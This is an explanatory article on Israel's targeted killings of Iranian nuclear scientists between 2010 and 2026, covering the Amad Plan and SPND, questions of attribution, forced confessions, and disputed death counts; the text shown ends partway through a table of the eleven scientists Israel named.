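# The targeted killing of nuclear scientists, and whether AI could replace the expertise that is lost

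## What do scientists contribute to a nuclear weapons programme?

Targeted killing is the deliberate killing by a state of a chosen individual who is not in its custody. Since 2010, a number of scientists from Iran's nuclear programme have been killed this way. Outside observers attributed the early attacks to Israel, which did not claim them. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran that began on 13 June 2025 (the June 2025 war), the Israeli military killed a larger group of scientists, publicly claimed the killings, and published eleven names.

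Killing nuclear scientists is a form of counterproliferation, the active measures, from sanctions to sabotage and force, that governments use to try to stop a state from getting nuclear weapons. Most of these measures target money, machines or buildings. The case for killing scientists depends on the belief that a weapons programme needs particular people whom it cannot quickly replace. Analysts have long disputed that belief, and rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) gives a new reason to doubt it, because a programme might now get some of its dead experts' knowledge from an AI system. Judging whether these scientists can be replaced requires some idea of what they do.

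### Material and weapon

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has two different jobs to do. It must make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and it must turn that material into a usable weapon. The second job is called weaponization.

Iran's known route to fissile material is enrichment, which means raising the share of the fissile isotope in uranium. Gas centrifuges can produce both the low level of enrichment that power reactors need and the much higher level that weapons need. Enrichment is an industrial process that takes halls full of centrifuges, a steady supply of feed material and a large workforce, so a plant is hard to hide and possible to bomb. Natanz, the enrichment site about 140 miles south of Tehran, was a target in 2010 and 2021 before Israel struck it again in June 2025, according to CSIS's *What Do the Israeli Strikes Mean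 for Iran's Nuclear Program?* In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* described the enrichment plants as the heart of the programme. The June 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged all the known plants except one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen.

Weaponization takes up much less space, because its specialists in explosives, neutron physics, computer simulation, measurement and missile engineering can do much of their work in offices, university laboratories and small test sites. Few people in any country have applied those fields to a weapon. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, used this point to defend the killings of June 2025. In remarks reported by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, he said that "learning physics and understanding uranium is one thing", but that making a warhead that fits on a missile was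 far more complex.

The contrast has limits, because weaponization needs some buildings and equipment, which Israel also bombed, and enrichment depends on skill as well as machinery. The limits in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers originally kept Iran a year away from making enough material for a bomb. Before the war, American officials estimated that Iran would need less than a year even if it returned to those limits, because its engineers had learned so much from running better centrifuges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

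The same briefing gives separate American estimates for producing fissile material and for weaponization. At the time of the 2015 deal, US intelligence put weaponization at about one year. The deal's restrictions kept fissile material at least a year away as well, and Iran could have worked on both at once. By March 2022, a State Department official put the time to produce enough material for one weapon at as little as one week. A month later, another official still gave about a year for weaponization, a figure that took account of "assessed knowledge gaps". General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said in 2023 that it would take several months, but did not explain his assumptions. On either estimate, weaponization, which depends on specialist know-how, had become slower than producing the material, which helps to explain why the specialists came to matter so much. The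 bombing of the enrichment plants has since made that comparison uncertain. American and Iranian officials say that Iran has not resumed enrichment, and the Congressional Research Service calls the current timeline unclear.

### Who does what in Iran

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) runs the country's declared nuclear programme, including the enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, inspects declared nuclear activities. Since the June 2025 war, its inspectors have visited only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September 2026. Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites, and in November 2026 it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

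Weapons work developed separately, on the military side. According to information in the fullest official reconstruction, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), it began in the late 1980s at the Physics Research Centre. In the early 2000s it was consolidated under the Amad Plan, an organised nuclear weapons project led by the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran's leaders halted the Amad Plan in its original form in late 2003. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told its board that the activities had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical competences.

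In February 2011 Fakhrizadeh founded the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials as SPND, which inherited people and work from the Amad Plan. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls it the direct successor to the earlier weapons programme. An American sanctions announcement of March 2019, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program*, put its staff at as many as 1,500, including many researchers from the Amad Plan. That figure covers more than weapons specialists, because the SPND groups named in the announcement also work on lasers, acoustics, cyber defence, biotechnology and cognitive science. Since 2024 SPND has had its own legal standing and budget under the defence ministry. It is also exempt from Iran's public accounting rules, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iranian weapons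 programmes.

Iran's universities train the programme's staff and give many of them a public career. The Hoover Institution's *Iran's S&T Ecosystem* (2025), a guide for American research security officers, counts about 440 civilian universities and 20 with military or security ties. The defence minister appoints the president of one of the 20, Malek Ashtar University of Technology. Another, Imam Hossein University, educates members of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most politically powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Civilian departments also do defence work, often as part of their ordinary research, and offer the military a larger pool of talent than its own institutions do. At Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, senior scientists from the nuclear programme founded and staffed the department of nuclear engineering. The Hoover guide treats the university as civilian, but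 Iran Watch lists it as subordinate to the defence ministry.

People moved freely between these institutions. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who died in the strikes of June 2025, had been a leading figure in the Amad Plan, headed the physics department at Imam Hossein University, ran the AEOI from 2011 to 2013 and later sat in parliament. It is therefore hard to tell from an organisation chart what a scientist knew, or whether he was working on a weapon at a particular time.

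### The reorganisation of 2003

Minutes of meetings held in August and September 2003 show how Iran's weapons managers valued their staff. The minutes are part of the Nuclear Archive, the Amad Plan records that Israel took from Tehran in 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, has published extracts in two reports. *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, 2018) gives the longer account of the meetings. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* followed in July 2025.

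The institute favours a hard line on Iran. In a 2018 report, it faulted the nuclear deal for leaving past weapons work unexamined and disputed the American finding that this work halted in 2003. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington group with hawkish views on Iran, published the same report (FDD, 2018).

The meetings came at a bad time for the programme, because American troops had taken Baghdad that spring and the IAEA was uncovering one undeclared Iranian site after another. A technical committee of the Amad Plan met eight times to work out how to carry out new instructions from the defence minister. Its members sorted their projects into "overt" work, which they could explain as something else, and "covert" work, for which they had no innocent explanation. A planning document proposed two new university centres to house part of the overt work. The centres would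 officially have no link to the weapons project, but its leaders would have a say in who ran them.

Participants repeatedly raised the subject of staff. One insisted that the number of people in the two parts would not fall. Masoud Alimohammadi, a physicist who was killed in an attack in 2010, wanted the records of all scientific activities gathered and written up, and added, "We should not lose quality staff". Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist whom Israel killed in June 2025, also wanted past work documented. In October 2003 Fakhrizadeh wrote that the general aim was to announce the closure of the Amad Plan while "special activities" continued under the heading of scientific know-how.

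The extracts are hard to verify because Israel supplied the minutes as slides, in its own translation and without the Persian original. The institute's two reports also attribute the remark about staff numbers to different men. Albright and colleagues name a defence ministry official, Hadavi, while the 2025 report names Tehranchi. Such errors are a reason not to rely too heavily on any one man's words. The general picture has better support, because in 2011, years before Israel seized the archive, the IAEA already had information that the Amad Plan's staff had fully recorded their work when the plan stopped.

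Accounts of what happened afterwards differ more. Albright and colleagues argue that the weapons programme carried on in a smaller, scattered form. The IAEA concluded that some activities took place after 2003 but were not part of a coordinated effort, and US intelligence has held that Iran halted the programme in 2003. All three accounts are consistent with many of the specialists having stayed in state employment, close enough to one another to resume the work if ordered to.

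Iran has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful. In its 2015 submission to the IAEA, it denied any coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive device, and denied that the Amad Plan had existed as part of one. In the talks that followed, however, it confirmed much of the agency's information about the organisations involved. In a memorandum of understanding with the United States in June 2026, Iran reaffirmed that it "shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons".

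Iran's adversaries gave some support to its denial of a current weapons programme, though not to its denial of a past one. A public US intelligence assessment in 2025 stated that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor at the IAEA, said in March 2026 that the agency had had no information in June 2025 of a structured programme to build one. However, American intelligence officials had stated in 2024 that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device, then omitted that statement from later assessments. Iran Watch also cites reports that SPND staff had resumed experiments at two former Amad Plan sites from 2023. If the public American assessment was right, the scientists who died in June 2025 were part of a capability that Iran was keeping in reserve, not a project that was then building a bomb.

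### Written and unwritten knowledge

The committee of 2003 wanted to keep both its papers and its people. Papers can preserve explicit knowledge, which can be written down and learned from the writing. People also have tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that they gain by practice and find hard or impossible to pass on in writing alone. A bread recipe gives the weight of the flour and the heat of the oven, but a baker knows by the feel of the dough when to stop kneading, and a beginner with the same recipe will spoil some loaves before learning when to stop.

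The arms control writer Agahi (2026) points out in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that nuclear programmes need both explicit and tacit knowledge. Researchers have studied how much of it is tacit since the 1990s. Explicit knowledge survives as long as somebody keeps a copy, but tacit knowledge lasts only while experienced people go on working and training others. This gives the committee a practical reason to be concerned for its staff.

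A spokesman for the AEOI said in June 2025 that knowledge of nuclear energy "cannot be destroyed", a view that many Western experts shared at the time, as Dawn reported. The Institute for Science and International Security answers that people can forget, lose or suppress knowledge, and have often done so. The spokesman's claim is true of general nuclear physics, which thousands of Iranian graduates understand, too many for any campaign of killing to remove that knowledge. The Institute's answer applies to experience of a particular secret project, which far fewer people have, and those people are growing old. The eleven scientists whom the Israeli military named in 2025 had an average age of 60.

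### What the killings are meant to achieve

Killing a scientist could set back a weapons programme by removing knowledge, frightening other people away from the work, or disrupting the organisation.

Israel's most plainly stated purpose is to remove knowledge. Its military called the scientists it killed in June 2025 "key factors in the development of Iranian nuclear weapons" and their deaths a significant blow to Iran's ability to acquire such weapons (statement reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict*, 2025). The damage depends on who else has the same knowledge and on the replacement time, which is how long a programme needs before a successor can do the lost expert's work. Secrecy probably makes the damage worse. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks it likely that only a few people knew how all the parts were meant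 to fit together, because the programme was so guarded. This is an inference from how secret programmes work, and nobody outside Iran can check it.

The fear created by a killing also affects people who may never have met the victim. During the June 2025 war, by the institute's account, Israel used social media to threaten a far larger group of Iranian scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons. Such a threat can deter people only if they know who is making it and why. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* notes that states had historically targeted individual scientists in secret, whereas Israel took responsibility in June 2025 and announced its purpose. The United States had tried a milder version of this in 2019, when its sanctions announcement told Iran's "next generation of scientists" that they could do honourable work elsewhere or risk their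 careers and their access to the outside world.

How much a killing disrupts a programme depends more on the scientist's role in the organisation than on his knowledge of physics. At least six of the eleven men on the Israeli list had been senior managers at SPND, and ten had held university posts, so their deaths removed people who ran groups, chose recruits and supervised students. Israel also offered rewards and safety to Iranians who would inform on secret nuclear work. A manager who suspects an informant has reason to tell each of his staff less, which would leave fewer people able to take over when a colleague dies.

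## Which Iranian scientists were killed between 2010 and 2020?

Between January 2010 and November 2020, attackers killed five men who appear on nearly every list of Iran's assassinated nuclear scientists: Masoud Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The first four died within two years, and Fakhrizadeh died almost nine years after the fourth. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived an attack in 2010. Only some of the five who were killed had a clear connection to weapons work.

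### Hosseinpour and the disputed count

Some lists start earlier, with Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist who died on 15 January 2007. In *Overview*, the former American non-proliferation official Tobey (2020) says Hosseinpour had won a military prize for work at the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. Nobody reported his death for six days, and early accounts attributed it to gas poisoning. Tobey acknowledges that it may have been an industrial accident. An unnamed source told Iran's Fars news agency that Hosseinpour had never worked at the Isfahan site and had died in his sleep from the fumes of a faulty gas heater.

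That February, Stratfor, a private American intelligence company, cited sources close to Israeli intelligence in claiming that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had killed Hosseinpour with radioactive poison. The head of the AEOI denied that anyone had assassinated him, and Meir Amit, a former head of the Mossad, called the claim baseless. In 2014 Hosseinpour's sister said Iran's own Revolutionary Guards had killed him for refusing to work on enrichment for weapons. These accounts contradict one another, and none has enough evidence to rule out the others, so his death is not a confirmed killing.

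Some sources count five deaths before the June 2025 war and others six, probably because only some include him. The Iran Primer counts five from 2010 onwards, including Fakhrizadeh. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six. *How a robot killed Iran's nuke scientist*, by the journalists Bergman and Fassihi (2021), also counts six: five from 2007 onwards, plus Fakhrizadeh.

Other counts include more people. In January 2012 Zenko, in *Iranian Scientists and U.S. Targeted Killings*, called Ahmadi Roshan the fifth victim since 2007, but his count included officials as well as scientists, and covered the missile programme as well as the nuclear one. Some totals are as high as ten. There are fewer named cases than that, so these totals must include others, perhaps missile engineers or people who died alongside the scientists.

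### Four deaths in two years

Alimohammadi was a physics professor at the University of Tehran. A bomb killed him outside his home on 12 January 2010 and wounded two other people. The government described him as a nuclear scientist but said he did not work for the AEOI. Some opposition sources claimed the government had killed him because he supported the opposition.

His link to weapons work became much clearer after Israel took the Nuclear Archive in 2018. The minutes of the 2003 meetings show that he helped decide which parts of the Amad Plan to hide. According to the institute, he argued that neutron research had to stay secret because the managers had "no explanation" for it.

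Shahriari taught nuclear engineering at Shahid Beheshti University. A bomb killed him in his car on 29 November 2010 and injured his wife and bodyguard. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the AEOI, said that Shahriari had worked on one of the country's biggest nuclear projects, but did not say which. Zero Day's *Going Nuclear* describes him as an expert in neutron transport, a field that matters for reactors as well as bombs, and as outranked only by political appointees in the nuclear programme.

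At the time, The Guardian reported that Shahriari had no known links to banned nuclear work, but the archive suggests that he did. In the 2003 minutes, a man called Majid, whom the institute identifies as Shahriari, defines "overt" work. The institute counts Shahriari, Alimohammadi, Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh among the leaders of the Amad Plan. All four had worked together in the 1990s, when the government brought in more than 200 experts to draw up a national nuclear plan. The minutes became public through Israel, which most observers hold responsible for the killings, so much of the case that the attackers chose men who mattered to a weapons programme comes from the suspected attacker.

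On the morning that Shahriari died, a second bomb injured Abbasi-Davani and his wife in another part of Tehran. Abbasi-Davani was a professor at Imam Hossein University, an adviser to the defence ministry and one of Iran's few experts in isotope separation, which is used to enrich uranium. His military connection was already public, because the UN Security Council had sanctioned him in 2007 as a senior defence ministry scientist.

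Iran made Abbasi-Davani head of the AEOI in 2011. That September he told the IAEA's general conference that international sanctions documents had listed the names and addresses of scientists who were later attacked, and he urged the agency to "clear its name" of helping to prepare the killings. Tobey points out that Abbasi-Davani offered no evidence. He was killed in the strikes of June 2025.

Gunmen shot Rezaeinejad dead in Tehran on 23 July 2011 and wounded his wife. State media first identified him as Darioush Rezaei, a physics professor, but withdrew this hours later and called him Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electronics student. He was a postgraduate in electrical engineering who also worked at a national security research facility. A deputy interior minister denied that he had any part in the nuclear programme.

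The mix-up led to a theory that the killers had also confused the two names, but the evidence leans against it. A sceptical opinion piece published by FDD raised the possibility and left it open. According to The Iran Primer, a foreign official and a former UN inspector both alleged that Rezaeinejad's engineering work had a use in nuclear weapons. In his speech to the IAEA, Abbasi-Davani named Rezaeinejad among "our scientists and experts", which contradicts the deputy minister but does not establish a weapons role.

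Ahmadi Roshan, a 32-year-old chemical engineering graduate, died with his driver when a bomb hit their car on 11 January 2012. VOA (2012) reported that the blast also wounded a passer-by, while The Iran Primer reports at least two people injured. Iran described him as a supervisor at the Natanz enrichment plant. The FDD piece says he worked in the plant's purchasing office and argues that Iran could easily find another administrator. That may understate his importance, since sanctions make it hard for a nuclear programme to buy what it needs.

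Ahmadi Roshan has the weakest public link to weaponization of the five men. Statements by Iran and others place him in the declared enrichment programme. FDD (2025) nevertheless states that Israel killed five scientists between 2007 and 2012, all of whom belonged to the Amad Plan or the work that followed it. The day after Ahmadi Roshan's death, Topychkanov (2012), in *Fourth Iranian Nuclear Scientist Killed in Car Blast*, said that it was very difficult to judge how important any of the victims had been.

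### Who was responsible

Iran blamed Israel for all of these attacks, usually together with the United States and sometimes with Britain. It published little evidence for this. After Ahmadi Roshan's death, its UN ambassador wrote that Iran had "firm evidence" of foreign involvement, but Zenko notes that he provided none.

Israel neither admitted nor clearly denied a role. Some Israelis rejected the accusation, including Yitzhak Ben-Israel, a retired general who did not speak for the government. Israel Hayom's *Israeli officials reject report Mossad killed Iranian scientist* quoted him calling the press reports "completely disconnected from reality". Moshe Ya'alon, the defence minister, told the German magazine Der Spiegel in 2015 that he was not responsible for the life expectancy of Iranian scientists.

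The better evidence comes from Western officials, almost all of them anonymous. In January 2012 Time magazine cited Western intelligence sources who said that the Mossad had killed Ahmadi Roshan, and it hinted that Israel was behind three earlier deaths (JTA's *Israel was behind Iranian scientist’s death, Time reports*). A month later NBC News reported that members of the People's Mujahedin of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, had carried out the attacks with Israeli money, weapons and training. At the time, the United States listed the MEK as a terrorist organisation.

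NBC attributed this claim to American officials, but they differed on the MEK's role. According to extracts in Opinio Juris' *NBC* (2012), a post on an international law blog, two senior officials confirmed it, while a third said that it "hasn't been clearly confirmed yet". The Hill's *Israel teams with Iranian terror group in assassinations* names Mohammad Javad Larijani, a senior aide to Iran's Supreme Leader, as the source for the claim that the Mossad trained and paid the group. Larijani had a strong motive to discredit both Israel and the MEK, and the MEK had already called the accusation "absolutely false". The case for Israeli responsibility is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular group of attackers inside Iran.

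American officials denied any involvement in the killings. After the first, in January 2010, a State Department spokesperson called the accusation "absurd". After the November attacks, another spokesman condemned terrorism in general and said he had no information. The denials had become much more emphatic by January 2012, when Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, flatly denied any American involvement in violence in Iran. Zenko, who compares the three statements, thought it highly doubtful that President Obama had approved the killing of civilian scientists. He also argued that American secrecy about drone strikes in other countries made such denials harder to believe. The NBC report partly supports the denial, because its sources said the administration knew of the campaign but had no direct involvement.

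The confessions presented by Iran's courts and state television add very little evidence. Majid Jamali Fashi confessed on television in 2011 to killing Alimohammadi for the Mossad, and Iran hanged him in May 2012, but his guilt remains uncertain. Time later reported that Western intelligence officials considered his confession genuine. However, state television also displayed what it said was his Israeli passport, and the BBC journalist Gol reports in *'Iran tortured me into confessing to be an Israeli spy'* that this appears to be an altered picture from Wikipedia.

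The case against Mazyar Ebrahimi collapsed. Ebrahimi ran a company that set up television studios, and the intelligence ministry arrested him in June 2012. That August, he and eleven others confessed on state television to killing five scientists since 2010, according to Amnesty International's *Iran TV “confessions” breach suspects’ rights* (2012). Only four had died in that period. Ebrahimi told Gol that he agreed to confess after about 40 days of torture and that the ministry wrote the script.

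His interrogators then wanted him to take the blame for an explosion that had killed scores of missile experts at a Revolutionary Guards site in 2011. This led an intelligence officer from the Guards, a rival service, to question him, and the officer found obvious contradictions in his story. The beatings stopped and the ministry apologised, but Iran kept him in prison for another 26 months.

A prosecutor announced charges against 18 people in March 2013. They were never tried, and the authorities quietly released all the accused, IranWire reported. In August 2019 a government spokesman, Ali Rabiei, conceded that officials had handled some of the cases unprofessionally and said the victims had received compensation. He also insisted that some of the confessions were true, but did not explain how to tell which ones (Iran International's *Iran's government confirms torture and forced confession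 claims*).

### The pause

The attacks on scientists stopped after Ahmadi Roshan's death. Dan Raviv, who co-wrote a history of Israeli intelligence, gave two reasons in CBS News' *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists* in March 2014. Sources close to Israel's intelligence agencies told him that they had felt pressure from the Obama administration to end the killings while it was negotiating with Iran. Mossad officials had also decided that the campaign had become too dangerous, because they did not want Iran to capture and hang their best agents. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had reportedly told the Mossad to look instead for evidence that Iran was cheating on the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013.

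Bergman and Fassihi date the start of the pause to 2012, when the United States began the talks that led to the 2015 deal. That date fits the known deaths better than the date of the interim agreement does. No scientist on the usual lists died between January 2012 and November 2020, so the gap had already lasted almost two years when the interim agreement was reached. American pressure could explain the whole gap only if that pressure began with the first contacts. The Mossad's fear for its agents fits the timing at least as well. Iran was arresting many people at the time, more than 100 of whom were accused of spying, according to Gol. Mass arrests can endanger real agents even when most of the prisoners are innocent.

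### Fakhrizadeh and the Nuclear Archive

Fakhrizadeh was by far the most senior of the five. He had led the Amad Plan, founded SPND and run several research programmes for the defence ministry. A former Pentagon official quoted in the Las Vegas Sun said he also held a high rank in the Revolutionary Guards. Few Iranians had heard of him before the UN sanctioned him in 2007 and the United States did so in 2008. Bergman and Fassihi report that Israel had wanted to kill him for at least 14 years.

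Israel believed that Fakhrizadeh had kept the weapons programme going after 2003 by spreading its parts across different agencies under his direction. In 2008 Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert played President George W. Bush a recording of Fakhrizadeh talking to a colleague. Three people who heard it said he spoke explicitly about a continuing effort to develop a nuclear warhead, according to Daily Alert's (2021) summary of Bergman and Fassihi's reporting. If they remembered it correctly, the recording contradicts the American finding that Iran had halted such work in 2003. It cannot show what Fakhrizadeh was working on when he died in 2020.

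The Nuclear Archive made Fakhrizadeh famous. Yossi Cohen, who led the Mossad from 2016 to 2021, later told the French magazine Le Point that when he took over, Israel had intelligence that Fakhrizadeh had collected papers from sites across Iran and moved them to a single secret location. Cohen ordered his staff to find the papers and bring all of them to Israel, which they did in January 2018 (Ynetnews). They took tens of thousands of documents, according to RNZ (2021).

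Netanyahu presented some of the papers at a news conference that year. He argued that they proved Iran still had an active weapons programme, and told his audience to "remember that name", meaning Fakhrizadeh's. Records of a project that ended in 2003 could show that Iran had kept its knowledge, but they were weak evidence of what it was doing in 2018. Cohen says Donald Trump relied partly on the papers when he withdrew from the nuclear deal that May, but Cohen had a memoir about to appear in France and so had an interest in making the operation sound important.

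With the deal abandoned, Israel wanted to resume its campaign. Israeli and American leaders met several times in late 2019 and early 2020. In late February 2020 Cohen gave the Americans a list of possible operations that included killing Fakhrizadeh, and an official who was present said that those briefed on the plan supported it (Asharq Al-Awsat's *New Details Emerge About Fakhrizadeh's Assassination*). If that official was right, American policy had reversed since 2014.

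On 27 November 2020 a remotely operated gun killed Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran. His wife, who was travelling with him, survived.

Analysts disagreed from the start about why Fakhrizadeh was killed. Perkovich (2020) argued in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?* that the killing was meant less to prevent a bomb than to embarrass Iran's government and obstruct its diplomacy with Joe Biden, who had just been elected US president. He described the weapons programme Fakhrizadeh had led as suspended, so there would be little for his death to stop. Fassihi, who covered the killing for The New York Times, told WNYC Studios she thought it was meant both to delay the nuclear programme and to damage the prospects for talks.

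The dates support her view better than Perkovich's. Cohen had proposed the killing in February, more than eight months before the election, so a wish to thwart Biden cannot have been the original reason. That wish may have affected the timing, since Fakhrizadeh was killed less than four weeks after the election.

Israel's responsibility is better established for this killing than for the earlier ones. Its intelligence minister, Eli Cohen, said at the time that he did not know who had done it, but a senior American official told CNN that it was Israel. In January 2023 Iranian state media aired another doubtful confession, in which Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister with British nationality, said he had played a part. In a separate recording, he said his captors had tortured him for months (Reuters' *Iran video links detained British-Iranian to death of nuclear scientist* (2023)).

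The closest thing to an Israeli admission came from Yossi Cohen in a television interview in June 2021, days after he left the Mossad. He hinted that Israel had a part in Fakhrizadeh's death and warned that other scientists in the programme could become targets. He also spoke of what might happen if a scientist were "willing to change career" (Dawn's *Ex-Mossad chief signals Israel attacked Iran’s nuclear assets*).

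## Which scientists were killed in June 2025 and in 2026?

Cohen warned in 2021 that other scientists could become targets. In the early hours of 13 June 2025, at the start of its war with Iran, Israel bombed the homes of a group of scientists in Tehran. Nine of them were dead by the next day, nearly twice as many as had died in attacks over the previous fifteen years.

This time Israel claimed the killings immediately. On 14 June Netanyahu announced that his forces had killed the "senior technologists who are leading the race to build atomic weapons", although neither US intelligence nor the IAEA had reported such a race. In the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, Israel killed the head of SPND and his predecessor. An air strike a month later reportedly killed SPND's head of research.

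### The first night

Much of the detail about the first night comes from Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), an American television documentary made with The Washington Post and two investigative groups. Its reporter visited several bombed buildings in September 2025 with Iranian government minders. His colleagues in the United States compared what he sent them with satellite images and video, and confirmed where Tehranchi and three other professors, Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Mansour Asgari, had died. A resident said the strike on Zolfaghari's home came at about 3.30 in the morning, almost exactly when another hit Tehranchi's. The film-makers took the timing as a sign that Israel wanted to give none of its targets a chance to hide.

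Accounts of Abbasi-Davani's death differ. Frontline says he died in a separate strike less than two hours after Tehranchi. The Institute for Science and International Security says he died in the building where Tehranchi lived. Frontline's reporter had been inside that building, which gives its version a little more weight, but neither account gives a basis for its claim. *We'll Go No More Enriching*, an American commentary from the Irregular Warfare Initiative that supports the campaign, describes the strikes as simultaneous. If Frontline is right, they were close together but not quite simultaneous.

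An Israeli officer who helped plan the killings told The Washington Post that they had taken years to prepare. His team mapped about 100 scientists and then picked the most valuable. He spoke anonymously and was defending his own operation, but his account fits the list of names Israel published, most of whom were senior men. One expert told the Post that Israel had probably targeted older scientists to destroy the programme's "brain trust".

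At least two targets survived a first attack but were killed later. Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, an explosives specialist who led a group at SPND, escaped an attack on 13 June that killed his 17-year-old son, according to an Associated Press report published in Dawn. Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, survived another attack during the war, but his wife, Masoumeh Pirhadi, died.

### Deaths later in the war

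Israel kept killing scientists until the last hours of the war. Early on 20 June, a strike on a home in Gisha Street in Tehran killed a man and his wife and injured their daughter. Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war, describes him as reportedly a nuclear scientist. Israel Hayom's *Senior nuclear scientist killed in targeted Tehran strike* (2025) probably refers to the same man. A source told the BBC that the home was a safe house, and that plainclothes officers and members of the Basij militia had been inside with the scientist. If so, Iran was already trying to protect its scientists a week into the war, but Israel could still find at least one.

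Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, reported the death of Mostafa Sadati-Armaki, a nuclear physicist at Shahid Beheshti University. Soleiman Soleimani, a chemical engineer, died on 23 June. Airwars could not establish exactly where he died, and its sources were unsure whether he had worked for the AEOI, SPND or neither.

Seddighi Saber had fled to a relative's house in the northern province of Gilan, about six hours by road from Tehran. Less than three hours before the ceasefire began, a strike destroyed the house with him and his relatives inside, according to Ynet's *‘Iran’s atomic bomb hope’*, which relied on the opposition-linked broadcaster Iran International.

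### Counting the dead

The published totals range from six to nineteen, partly because they date from different days and count different people. On 13 June, dpa's *At least six scientists killed in major Israeli attack on Iran* (2025) gave a first count from Iranian reports, which covered academics as well as nuclear scientists. FDD had nine names by 14 June. The Israeli military eventually listed eleven, adding Seddighi Saber and, it appears, Seyed Asghar Hashemitabar, a defence researcher.

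Other early reports gave a total of at least fourteen, which probably combined men on the Israeli list with some of the other names then appearing in Iranian media. The figure remained in use after the war, for example in *Iran sends its top nuclear scientists into hiding*, a short item in the Nepalese newspaper The Annapurna Express.

The count of nineteen comes from a July 2025 study by the Institute for Science and International Security, which added eight names from Iranian media to Israel's eleven. The institute found very little about the eight and could not link any of them to SPND or the Amad Plan. Two of them, Sadati-Armaki and Sayed Isar Tabatabai Ghomsheh, had a clear nuclear background and had published on reactor safety and on a process relevant to enrichment. Another, Seyed Hossein Mohseni Armaki, was an antenna specialist whose work had many military uses. Soleimani's last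 known field was turbine blades for engines, according to a source the institute quotes.

Some of the eight may not have been targets. Majid Tajan Jari, a young AI specialist, died in hospital after a building opposite his home exploded. The institute does not know whether Israel was targeting him. Tahereh Taheri died in a strike apparently aimed at her husband, Hashemitabar. She also had a doctorate, though reports differ on whether it was in chemical engineering or strategic military science.

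The identity of at least one of the dead scientists is also uncertain. Iranian media named a Mahdi Zakerian Amiri, but the only matching academic the institute could find specialized in international relations. An Iranian government letter of protest instead lists Mohammadreza Zakarian Amiri, a 33-year-old engineer and AI specialist. The institute could not resolve the discrepancy.

The total may also count one man twice. The institute lists Ali Bakouei Ketrimi among Israel's eleven and an "Ali Bekai Karimi", about whom it found almost nothing, among the other eight. On 14 June, Asghari (2025), writing for the Iranian news agency ISNA, named an Ali Bekaei Karimi as killed alongside Asgari and Saeed Borji, who are both on Israel's list. An obituary by the Iranian website Tirdadname (2025) traces Bakouei Ketrimi's family to a village called Ketrim, and a reporter or translator could easily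 change that unusual name to the common surname Karimi. This is only an inference from two spellings, but if it is correct, the institute's method gives a total of eighteen people.

Eleven is therefore the best-supported number for the people Israel targeted for their suspected weapons work. Adding Ghomsheh and Sadati-Armaki gives at least thirteen dead with a nuclear background, whatever the reason for those two deaths. Some coverage goes well beyond the evidence. Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'* described the institute's nineteen dead as senior nuclear scientists whom Israel had assassinated. The Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary refers to "dozens of nuclear weapons scientists" killed in 2025 and 2026, far more than the published names support.

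### The eleven men on Israel's list

The institute identified nine of the eleven as former Amad Plan scientists or engineers. All eleven had worked at SPND or been affiliated with it. Five had been professors at Shahid Beheshti University, and at least three had earned their doctorates in Russia. Their average age was 60, with the oldest born in 1955 and the youngest in 1978. The table gives their fields, their main posts, and the year of any American sanctions the institute mentions.

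| Name | Born | Field | Main posts | US sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | 1958 | Nuclear physics | Former head of the AEOI; Imam Hossein University | 2012 |
| Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi | 1965 | Physics, measurement | President of Islamic Azad University | 2019 |
| Ali Bakouei Ketrimi | 1966 | Physics, materials science | Tarbiat Modares University | None mentioned |
| Abdolhamid Minouchehr | 1962 | Reactor physics, simulation | Shahid Beheshti University | None mentioned |
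| Ahmadreza Zolfaghari | 1955 | Nuclear engineering, simulation | Shahid Beheshti University | None mentioned |
| Seyed Amir Hossein Feghhi | 1978 | Nuclear engineering, simulation | Former deputy head of the AEOI; Shahid Beheshti University | None mentioned |
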